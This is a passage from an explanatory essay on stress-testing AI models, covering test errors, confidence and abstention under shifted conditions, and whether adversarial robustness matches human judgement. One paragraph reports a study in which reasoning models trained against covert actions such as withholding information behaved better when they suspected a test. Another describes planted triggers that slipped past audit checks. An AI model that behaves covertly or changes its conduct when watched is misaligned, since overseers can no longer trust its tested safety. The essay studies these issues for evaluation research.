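A typical search generated between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and kept the worst, so a score of 100 per cent doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 refuses every harmless request. However, when the researchers reworded the prompts and collected many replies to each version, most kinds of fault still appeared in tens of per cent of the replies.

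Tülu 3 is the most informative case, because its developers have published its training data. About 250 examples taught it to reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" It then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions with true claims, the mistake became less common. In another test, they gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of a data-extraction task. Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen2-7B, a model with different training, hardly changed.

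In this case, the stress test led to a cause, which helps predict failures in use. A company whose documents use that layout can expect shorter and worse answers from Tülu 3, but the test doesn't measure how many of the company's documents use it.

### Why a test can mislead

Some test questions have wrong answers in the key, so a model can lose marks for answering correctly. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked part of a popular general-knowledge test and found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined.

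Testers may also accidentally alter a case in a way that changes the correct answer. Sex can be relevant to a person's risk of death, for example, so a model that changes its prediction when a tester changes the patient's sex isn't necessarily unfair. Language models can also give different answers when the same question is repeated, so testers should first repeat the unaltered question and then count only the changes beyond that ordinary variation.

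If a model saw the test questions during training, its original score is too high, and rewording the questions may seem to make the model worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain some of the high scores on MedQA. But they also attacked answers to HealthBench, a set of open-ended cases on which the best model, o3, had scored only 42 per cent. The attacks succeeded against 76 per cent of the answers. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that, so the models probably have a real weakness as well. A cleaner check for memorisation would be to write new questions of the same difficulty, without tricks, and see whether the score falls.

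A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

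This kind of error makes a model look safer than it is, while an adaptive attack makes it look worse than most users will find it, and the two don't cancel out. A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when the model could behave differently during one, either on purpose or because of its training, but it hardly matters for a detector that processes one X-ray at a time.

### Which tests have evidence behind them

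The best-supported stress tests imitate a change that will happen in use. Results on artificial blur give some indication of results on real blur, and images from an unfamiliar camera can reveal differences between retinal models that otherwise look identical. Tests that isolate one suspicious feature are also well supported when someone can trace the fault to its cause, as with Tülu 3's questions about inventors or the laterality markers that the Covid-19 detectors wrongly relied on. Such tests are better at predicting what will go wrong than how often it will happen.

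Little evidence supports using an average score over many artificial corruptions as a measure of general robustness. There is also little evidence for testing with small pixel attacks where nobody has a reason to attack, or for replacing real patients with simulated ones. Adaptive attacks on language models reveal weaknesses, but nobody has shown that the resulting failure rates predict the number of errors in a clinic.

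Frequency has to come from the place of use, and it needn't require confirmed diagnoses. Take the earlier example of a detector whose accuracy falls from 95 per cent on sharp images to 52 per cent at blur level 5. A clinic measures the blur in its own recent images and finds that 40 per cent are sharp and that 30, 15, 10, 4 and 1 per cent are at the five levels. The forecast is

0.40 × 95 + 0.30 × 94 + 0.15 × 92 + 0.10 × 85 + 0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 52 ≈ 92 per cent

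The clinic can write this figure down before it starts using the detector and compare it with the detector's accuracy on the first few hundred confirmed cases. If the detector is right in only 80 per cent of them, something other than blur is probably causing errors, and the testers should look for it before the clinic relies on the detector any further.

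## Whether a model's doubts survive a change of conditions

By the time a clinic has compared its forecast with a few hundred confirmed cases, some patients have already received wrong answers. Letting the model abstain when it is unsure could prevent some of this harm, because a model that becomes less confident under new conditions will pass more cases to people. Supporters of stress tests doubt that confidence will fall when it should, since a model's confidence comes from the same training as its answers.

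Researchers often don't check whether a model's confidence remains reliable when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) covers 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial images, and none of them measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, even under ordinary conditions.

In an invented example, the X-ray detector from earlier answers only when its confidence is at least 99 per cent. On familiar cases it answered 400 of 1,000 and got 8 of those wrong, a selective risk of 2 per cent. The hospital then buys a new scanner and uses it for a quarter of its images, and the detector mistakes something in the new images for a sign of disease.

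| Source of images | Images | Answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanners | 750 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| New scanner | 250 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 36 | 9% |

The detector still answers 40 per cent of cases, so staff who watch the number of referrals notice nothing. Raising the threshold could increase the error rate. If the 30 new errors are among the detector's most confident answers, a threshold that halves the number of answers to 200 leaves at least 30 errors, or 15 per cent.

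If the new images had made the detector less confident, it would have answered fewer of them, and the selective risk might have stayed near 2 per cent. A study has to report both coverage and selective risk after the change to tell these outcomes apart.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it with clean images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

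Average accuracy was 84 per cent on clean images, 34 per cent at the third level of cloud and 15 per cent at the fifth. Almost every model became overconfident. Withholding the least confident 10 per cent of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank towards zero as cloud or noise increased, and for a few models withholding them slightly lowered accuracy.

The researchers also counted confident errors, which made up 9.9 per cent of the altered test images on average. An image counted only if the model got it wrong with a confidence above 0.9 and the alteration had moved the model's internal representation of it by more than the median amount. The second condition excluded at least half of the images, so the full share of confident errors may be higher. The average was 14 per cent for models trained on satellite or aerial images and 6 per cent for those trained on ordinary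 photographs.

Lehmann and colleagues used the excess area under the risk–coverage curve to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The area is the average selective risk (the error rate among the answers included) as coverage rises from the most confident answer to all of them. The excess is the difference between this area and that of a perfect ranking, which puts every error last. Suppose a model gives five answers and one is wrong. If the model is least confident in the wrong answer, the selective risks are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, which average 0.04. If it is most confident in the wrong answer, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.46, so the excess is 0.42.

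The average excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud. This fivefold rise overstates how much the ranking deteriorated, because a less accurate model has more errors to put in the wrong place. With many cases and an accuracy of a, a random ranking has an area of 1 − a and a perfect one has an area of 1 − a + a ln a. The excess of a random ranking is therefore

(1 − a) − (1 − a + a ln a) = −a ln a

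Comparing the measured excess with this figure is fairer, but only approximate, because the comparison uses the average accuracy of all 16 models.

| Images | Accuracy | Measured excess | Excess if random | Measured as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

At the third level, confidence still ranked answers much better than chance, but it had lost about a third of its advantage. By the fifth level, it had lost more than half.

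The usual corrections did little. Temperature scaling, fitted to clean images, left the calibration error of the satellite-trained models at 0.40 under the third level of cloud. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat. A Gaussian process, a statistical model with a built-in measure of uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A buyer couldn't have avoided the problem by choosing the model with the best calibration on clean images either, because the models' ranking on clean images had almost nothing to do with their ranking at the third level of cloud (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

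The clouds were artificial, and at the fifth level they covered the whole image. Perhaps nobody could have classified some of those images, so the errors are less of a fault than the confidence that came with them.

### Engineering predictions outside the familiar range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods of estimating uncertainty on seven public datasets, using changes in conditions that engineers meet in practice. Each method had to give a range that would contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, and the researchers tuned it only on familiar data.

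Each method was tested at three levels of difficulty. The easiest used new cases from familiar conditions. Under a soft shift, the new cases were skewed towards one end of the familiar range. Under a hard shift, they came from outside that range or from a different regime, such as concrete older than any in the training data, an engine with a new type of fault, or an air-quality sensor in its first winter.

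The four conformal methods worked as intended under familiar conditions, with at least 94.6 per cent of their ranges containing the true value on every dataset. Under hard shift, average set coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always gave a range.

In one dataset on the heating needs of buildings, the training data stopped at windows of one size and the test used larger ones. Methods built from decision trees treat every window size beyond the largest in their training data the same way, so one of them predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre when the actual average was 25.4. Only 2 per cent of its predicted ranges contained the true value. Conformal calibration couldn't correct this error because it adjusts a range by an amount learned from data on which the predictions were good.

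Gaussian processes fail in the opposite way, because their predicted ranges widen with distance from the training data. On a dataset about ships, one version's ranges contained every true value but were too wide to be useful to an engineer, averaging twice the spread of all the values in the dataset.

The only method in the comparison that could abstain was weighted conformal prediction. It gives each calibration case x a weight

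w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is large if such cases are more common under the new conditions than under the old. The new case gets a weight too, and since its error is unknown, the method treats it as infinitely large. If the new case holds more than 5 per cent of the total weight, no finite range can meet the 95 per cent target, and the method abstains. Suppose a new case has a weight of 1. If the calibration weights add up to 99, its share is 1 per cent and the method answers. If few calibration cases resemble the new conditions and their weights add up to only 10, its share is 9 per cent and the method abstains.

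The method worked well under soft shift, where 95 per cent of the ranges it gave contained the true value, and 91 per cent did in the worst-served group. But it abstained on 76 per cent of cases in the smallest dataset. Under hard shift it abstained on 85 per cent of cases on average, and on 98 per cent in the five datasets where the new cases lay outside the familiar range. Abstaining is right there, because familiar data contain no information about errors in such conditions. It still gave ranges for 3 per cent of cases in the concrete dataset, about eight in each run, and a third of those ranges did not contain the true value.

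The air-quality sensor is a harder problem, because its winter readings looked ordinary. At most 1.6 per cent of them lay outside the familiar range on any single measurement, but cold weather and ageing had changed what a reading meant. From December to March, the Gaussian process's predicted ranges contained only 69 to 74 per cent of the true values each month. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68 per cent of the hours and was right about 95 per cent of the rest, although its guarantee doesn't cover changes of this kind.

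### Video with two thirds of the frames removed

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first showing it 15 to 18 frames from each video and then reducing the evidence to 6 frames.

| Result | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
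| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise missing evidence, because the number of frames fell by 67 per cent but its confidence fell by only about 3 per cent. But confidence should follow accuracy, which fell by only about 4 percentage points, presumably because six frames are enough to answer many of the questions. At the fixed threshold, the model answered fewer questions and its selective risk didn't rise, which is how a hospital would want its detector to behave after buying a new scanner.

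A second measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer letter, supports him better. When the model received six frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 77.3 per cent, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

### Questions that have no answer

People can also put a language model in unfamiliar conditions by asking a question it has no way to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or explains that it is missing.

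AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, lack necessary facts, are unclear, or rest on a false premise. Others depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by taking ordinary maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too readily. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A second language model marks the responses, and its verdicts matched those of human markers on 88 per cent of a sample.

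Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering, with the ordinary models their developers had started from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects where such training is supposed to help. One of them often invented the missing facts.

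This finding rests on only two pairs of open models, but other results support it. Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer made it more accurate, while its abstention stayed the same or fell. More reasoning had mixed results for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. A likely explanation is that training that rewards only correct answers teaches a model to answer every question, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues described for tests.

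The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* by testing five small open reasoning models on maths problems made unsolvable, for example by removing a key fact. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so for only 17 to 54 per cent of the unsolvable problems. Otherwise, the models either invented what was missing or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

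Liu and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for most of the models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning, the models could often explain what was wrong with a problem they would otherwise have answered. This evidence does not fully support the title's claim that the models "err knowingly", because a probe shows that activity differs between two kinds of problem, and part of that difference might reflect how the unsolvable ones were written.

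AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest models that Kalai and colleagues tested are from late 2025, so neither study covers the leading models of late 2026. In AbstentionBench, simply adding a standing instruction that described when to abstain increased abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals.

### Limits in principle

Better methods may fix some of these failures, but three arguments set limits on what any method can do.

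A conformal guarantee is an average over many patients, and a hospital might prefer a 90 per cent guarantee for each one. No method can usefully offer this if it has to work for every possible relation between images and diagnoses. Suppose no two X-rays are exactly alike, and that patients whose images are almost identical to a new patient's have pneumonia in one world and Covid-19 in another, with everything else the same. If such images are rare enough, the calibration set almost certainly contains none, so the method treats the new patient the same way in both worlds. To meet the guarantee in both, it must include pneumonia and Covid-19 each at least 90 per cent of the time. The same goes for the third diagnosis, "neither", so its sets contain at least 2.7 of the three diagnoses on average. The hospital could do equally well without looking at the X-ray, by listing all three diagnoses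 for nine patients in ten and none for the tenth.

The argument assumes that almost identical images can have unrelated diagnoses. A hospital that can rule this out may get useful prediction sets. A hospital can also settle for a guarantee that holds for each large group of patients. Lawal and colleagues note the same limit and therefore report results for the worst-served group. Under soft shift, most of their methods had coverage 5 to 10 percentage points lower in that group than on average.

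A detector trained only on familiar X-rays is not guaranteed to recognise unfamiliar ones. It must accept new images that resemble those it was trained on, or it would reject every new patient. It could therefore accept unfamiliar cases too, and nothing in the familiar data rules this out. A new virus, for example, might cause the same shadows as an old one. This argument assumes that unfamiliar cases can be of any kind. If a hospital is worried about one kind in particular, such as implants, it can collect examples and train a detector to find them.

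The newest argument concerns hidden faults. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a sound model and a faulty one can be identical on every measure of their predictions. Let v be a feature that is 0 in every test case, such as a mark that appears on none of the test images. The sound model gives each case a score s(x), and the faulty one gives it

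s(x) + W·v

In every test v is 0, so both models give the same answers and have the same accuracy, calibration and set coverage. When the mark appears after deployment, v is 1, and a large W changes the faulty model's answers. An inspector who could read the model's weights would see W before that happened.

The proof is correct, but it covers only tests on cases where v is 0, so it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. A stress tester who adds the mark to an image can see the fault from the predictions alone, much as swapping the laterality markers exposed the Covid-19 detectors. Shakhovska and colleagues accept that the theorem also doesn't cover monitors with access to the inputs during use. However, they conclude that nobody can certify a closed model against such faults without access to its workings, which follows only if the tester can't choose the inputs.

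Finding an input that triggers the fault may still be hopeless in practice. If the trigger is five particular words in a row and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences to try. Ordinary testing has a better chance if the trigger is merely rare. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 random test images would probably include a mark found on one image in 1,000, though testers might overlook a single wrong answer.

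Examining a model's workings doesn't always reveal a problem either. In one experiment, researchers planted a cue in the training data of a model that predicted which Telegram messages would be widely shared. As they added the cue to more messages, the share of messages they could manipulate rose from 28 to 88 per cent, while set coverage stayed at its target and measured accuracy improved. The score on their explanation check, which measures how far the model's reliance on each feature has drifted, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The rise was a real signal, but an auditor using the limit of 0.20 that the researchers set elsewhere in the paper would have passed the model. In a small language model, the check missed a planted trigger phrase because the phrase didn't occur in the texts used for checking.

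### Signals other than confidence

If confidence is unreliable after a shift, a system can measure how unusual the input is instead. One common score compares the model's representation z of a new image with the average μ for the training images:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the training representations vary in each direction, so a deviation counts more in directions where they vary little. Another option is the distance to the nearest training images.

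Shakhovska and colleagues tested a system that predicted which Reddit posts about the climate would attract the most engagement, using one model for the text and another for data about the author and community. When they damaged the text, the text model stayed confident, so weighting the two models by their confidence gave an error rate of 45 per cent, no better than a plain average. Weights that also reflected how far each model's inputs had drifted cut the error rate to 31 per cent. But when the researchers damaged the only good source in another dataset, no weighting helped, and the system should have abstained.

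They also built an abstention rule from three signals that need no new labels: drift in the inputs, drift in the explanations, and the model's uncertainty. Answering only the 70 per cent of cases with the lowest estimated risk reduced the error rate from 29 to 23 per cent on the Telegram messages and from 32 to 27 per cent on the Reddit posts. This is useful, but the error rates before the shift were 13 and 15 per cent, so most of the increase remained. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the combined signal and the yearly error rate on Reddit. There seem to have been only five yearly figures, in which case the two rankings differed in the order of one neighbouring pair. That is encouraging but not much evidence.

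Distance scores may work worst for the models that most need them, those with the most confident errors. In the satellite study, these models' representations changed least under cloud, noise and blur, though they lost just as much useful information as the others. A distance score based on them might therefore fail to detect the change in conditions. Lehmann and colleagues recommend research on such scores but didn't test whether the scores improve abstention.

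Monitoring internal activity has given better results on unsolvable maths problems. Liu and colleagues used their probe to detect when a model's activity suggested that a problem had no solution, and then prompted the model to abstain. The five models' abstention rates on unsolvable problems rose from 17–54 per cent to 61–78 per cent. Their accuracy on solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points.

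The probe alone would be a poor basis for blocking answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems are unsolvable, and the probe is right about 80 per cent of the unsolvable problems and 80 per cent of the solvable ones. It would flag 80 unsolvable problems but also 180 solvable ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be false. Prompting the model to reconsider is therefore more sensible than blocking its answer. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models don't have.

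### Checking answers under the new conditions

Fresh labels are confirmed answers for cases from the new conditions. They avoid the main weakness of the other remedies because they show directly whether a given input still means the same thing. Running the air-quality sensor beside a reference instrument for a few weeks in December would probably have exposed its problem, since about 30 per cent of the Gaussian process's ranges were missing the true value, instead of 5 per cent.

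The ranking determines how much a developer can repair with those labels. In the engineering study, the ranges from a group of five neural networks contained only 60 per cent of the true values under hard shift, but they were usually wider where the errors were larger. Stretching them all by a factor learned from fresh labels might therefore work, although Lawal and colleagues didn't try it. Ranges of equal width can also be stretched, but they still wouldn't show which predictions to distrust.

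The labels used for calibration also have to come from cases that are not in the training data. Lawal and colleagues calibrated their conformal methods for jet engines once with readings from new engines and once with other readings from engines in the training data. Calibrating on the training engines made the errors look too small and lowered the coverage of the prediction sets on new engines by 1 to 6 percentage points. A hospital would make the same mistake if it calibrated on other X-rays of patients in the training data.

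The hospital with the new scanner can detect a rise in selective risk by checking a modest number of cases. Suppose it confirms the diagnosis for 100 cases chosen at random from those the detector answers, and treats six or more errors as an alarm. If the selective risk has risen to 9 per cent, the alarm will go off about nine times in ten. If the risk is still 2 per cent, it will go off falsely less than twice in a hundred times.

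Sorting the errors by scanner would then show where they come from. If the detector is most confident where it is wrong, recalibration is unlikely to help with images from the new scanner, so the hospital should refer all of those images to radiologists. Coverage would fall from 40 to 30 per cent, and the selective risk would return to 2 per cent. To claim the same 2 per cent for the new scanner, the hospital would need to check about 150 of the detector's answers on its images and find no errors, by the 3/n rule. It might have to retrain the detector first.

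## Whether robustness and human judgement go together

Stress testers want a model to keep its answer when an image changes in ways that don't matter. Supporters of human-like judgement want it to rely on the same things people do. Adversarial training might achieve both. It trains a model to ignore small changes that people can't see, so the model has to use visible details instead, and its judgements might come to resemble people's. If so, a hospital could treat high robust accuracy as a sign that a detector's errors will make sense to its radiologists.

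### Features that mean nothing to people

The best-known argument that robustness and human judgement go together starts from an explanation of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that attacks work because models learn patterns that people can't perceive but that do predict the answer. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour ears or a tail over a faint texture that is equally predictive.

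They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x) over all images. Its usefulness under attack is the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but its usefulness falls below zero under attack. Two invented features show the difference:

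| Feature | Matches the label | Usefulness | Attacker can move it by | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 90% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Faint texture | 95% | 0.9 | 2 | −1.1 |

Ordinary training would favour the texture. Adversarial training would favour the ears, at some cost in clean accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first experiment, they took each image in a training set and altered an unrelated picture until a robust model's internal representation of the picture matched its representation of the image. The new pictures therefore contained mainly the features that the robust model used. A second model, trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, did well on normal test images and also resisted attacks. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the robust one, the newly trained model was accurate but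 had almost no robustness.

In a second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model misclassified it, then used the wrong answer as the label. To a person, the collection looked like dogs labelled "cat" and cats labelled "dog". Yet a new model trained on it classified normal, correctly labelled test images well. Only the alterations connected the images to their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help identify real cats and dogs. This would explain why an attack on one model often works on another, since both have probably learned the same patterns. It doesn't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, has built adversarial examples that don't use such patterns.

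Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns are useful in general. They trained models on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using several methods, most of which learn from images without labels. They then measured how much of the accuracy reached with ordinary images each model kept. On a collection of small photographs, a model trained with labels in the ordinary way kept 88 per cent of that accuracy with robust features and 65 per cent with non-robust ones. A model that learned by removing noise from images kept 86 per cent with robust features and 14 per cent with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

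They also cast doubt on the first experiment. Models trained on the "robust" images showed limited robustness under AutoAttack, and hardly any when they learned by the other methods. Robustness therefore depends on both how a model learns and what its training images contain.

The patterns may also be more meaningful than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small patterns entangled with ones that people understand. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels computers would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of the images.

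### Changes that mislead people too

If adversarial training leaves a model with features that people also use, changes designed to mislead the model should mislead people as well. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with pictures of animals. The researchers used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of one network to design changes to each picture, each with an L2 norm of at most 30. Online participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

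Changes designed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With changes of length 30 designed on a robust network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers tried to steer answers towards a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, had no effect.

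These changes are small only by some standards. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 30 spread evenly over the picture moves every value by about 20 of the usual 255 steps. It is also ten times as long as the changes the most effective network had trained on. But random changes of that length don't alter what people report, so the network had found the particular directions that affect those reports. The match was incomplete, because people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second copy of the robust network did.

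Studies of the brain provide similar evidence. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which images optimized on robust networks also affected the visual cortex of other primates, including *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025). They add that Prince and colleagues (2026) controlled such responses more strongly with adversarially trained models than with ordinary ones.

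Reznik and colleagues think this evidence leaves a gap. If the same change affects the judgements of both a model and a person, they share some sensitivities, but they may still draw the line between a lion and a truck in different places.

### Images that split robust models

To find the boundaries between categories, Reznik and colleagues used controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models disagree about them. Earlier researchers had built such images pixel by pixel, but when both models were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in them. Reznik and colleagues therefore limited their search to images from BigGAN, a program that generates pictures of objects.

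They chose four adversarially trained models and eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck. For each image, they assigned one category to each of two models, say "lion" (A) to the first and "garbage truck" (B) to the second. They then looked for the picture with the lowest value of

−ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B)

where p₁(A) is the first model's probability for "lion" and p₂(B) is the second's for "garbage truck". If both are 0.9, the value is 0.21. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 2.41, so the search favours pictures on which both models are confident and contradict each other. It adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, tried 22 pictures in each round and continued for up to 500 rounds. It used only the models' outputs, so gradient masking couldn't interfere.

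With six pairs of models and 56 ways to assign two of the eight categories, keeping the three most divisive images for each combination gave 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two categories and stating how sure they were, so ten people judged each image. The table shows each model's agreement with these people on images designed to make it disagree with another model, alongside its accuracy on ImageNet photographs under attack.

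| Model | Agreement with people | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 42.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 49.7% |

None of the agreement figures differs reliably from the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the images weren't too strange for people to classify consistently. The models agreed with people no more often on images that all ten people classified the same way, or when people said they were certain. A finer measure that also accounts for confidence showed a weak match for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L and no reliable match for the other two models.

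### Why the figures are close to 50 per cent

The design partly determines these results. The two models give opposite answers on every image, and a person has to choose one, so each choice agrees with exactly one model. The average over the four models must therefore be about 50 per cent, however well they match people in general. The four figures in the table average 50.0.

Reznik and colleagues reply that a single model could still have done well. When they simulated people whose choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent. They are right, but the other three would have had to average about 38 per cent to compensate. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the rest. It also shows that each can confidently disagree with a unanimous group of people, though it doesn't measure how often that happens.

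The results for models that were not used to make an image are more informative, because nothing forces their average to 50 per cent. Each of the original four models agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time on images designed to make two of the others disagree. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models on all 1,008 images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The models' agreement with participants was a little over half as far above chance as the participants' agreement with one another.

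Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Images were chosen because two robust models disagreed about them, not because two people did, and such images are probably difficult for other robust models too. Reznik and colleagues accept that individual people may also have blind spots, which are hard to find because nobody can show one person thousands of trial pictures.

### What this says about ordinary images

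None of the 1,008 images is a photograph, so we can't use the agreement figures to predict how well a model will do on a hospital's X-rays. The four models correctly classify between 71 and 80 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs when choosing from 1,000 categories. They would presumably agree with people nearly always if they only had to decide whether a normal photograph showed a lion or a garbage truck.

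The images are better evidence about whether robust accuracy can stand in for human alignment. Among the 17 further models, those with higher robust accuracy were not reliably closer to human judgement. But with only 17 models, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have been missed. All 17 were also already robust. The earlier work with simpler images compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring a model closer to human judgement than ordinary training does, but a high rank on a robustness leaderboard doesn't show how close it is.

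Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the limits of adversarial training, which keeps a model's answer stable within a small distance of real photographs. The generated images lie further out, where the training gives no direct guidance about where the line between two categories should run. They suggest trying models that learn what each category looks like as well as how to tell categories apart. Some models of this kind have made errors similar to people's. Developers can also train models on human similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with AligNet and found some gains in robustness to distribution shift.

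A hospital choosing between two detectors can use the method without generating any images. Suppose it runs both on 1,000 old X-rays and they disagree on 60. Confirmed diagnoses show that detector A was right on 45 of these and detector B on the other 15. Both make the same errors on the X-rays where they agree, so A makes 30 fewer errors in the 1,000. The hospital needs to check only 60 diagnoses to learn this, but it still doesn't know how many errors the detectors share.

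### When a model ignores too much

Robustness and human judgement can also conflict, because a model may become so insensitive to changes in its input that it ignores ones people notice. Tramèr and colleagues raised this problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), which Reznik and colleagues cite as a critique of the usual notion of robustness.

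Suppose a small nodule covers 144 pixels of an X-ray and makes each one brighter by a tenth of the full range. The length of this change is

√(144 × 0.1²) = 1.2

The images with and without the nodule are 1.2 apart, so a detector that keeps its answer under every change of length up to 2 must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Even a radius of 0.64 around each image is too large, because the point halfway between them is 0.6 from both and the detector can give only one answer there. A limit of 8 steps for each value would still allow the detector to give different answers for the two images, because the nodule changes the values by about 25 steps, more than twice the limit. Before demanding more robustness, a hospital should therefore find the smallest change that would alter a radiologist's diagnosis and keep the permitted changes below half that size.

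Standard scoring can hide this mistake, because testers usually keep the original label as the right answer for an attacked image. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, only about one in ten of people's answers still matched the original category at a length of 30. A model that answered exactly as those people did would have a robust accuracy of about 10 per cent on the same images, and a model that scored 50 per cent would be judging them less as people do.

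The changes in most robustness tests are much smaller, so the effect should be smaller too. But a high score still doesn't guarantee that a model agrees with people. If people see the original category in 950 of 1,000 attacked images, a model with a robust accuracy of 98 per cent on those images must disagree with people on at least 30 of them. Testers can check for this by showing people a sample of the attacked images, and can then remove those that no longer look like their label.

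### Whose judgement is the standard

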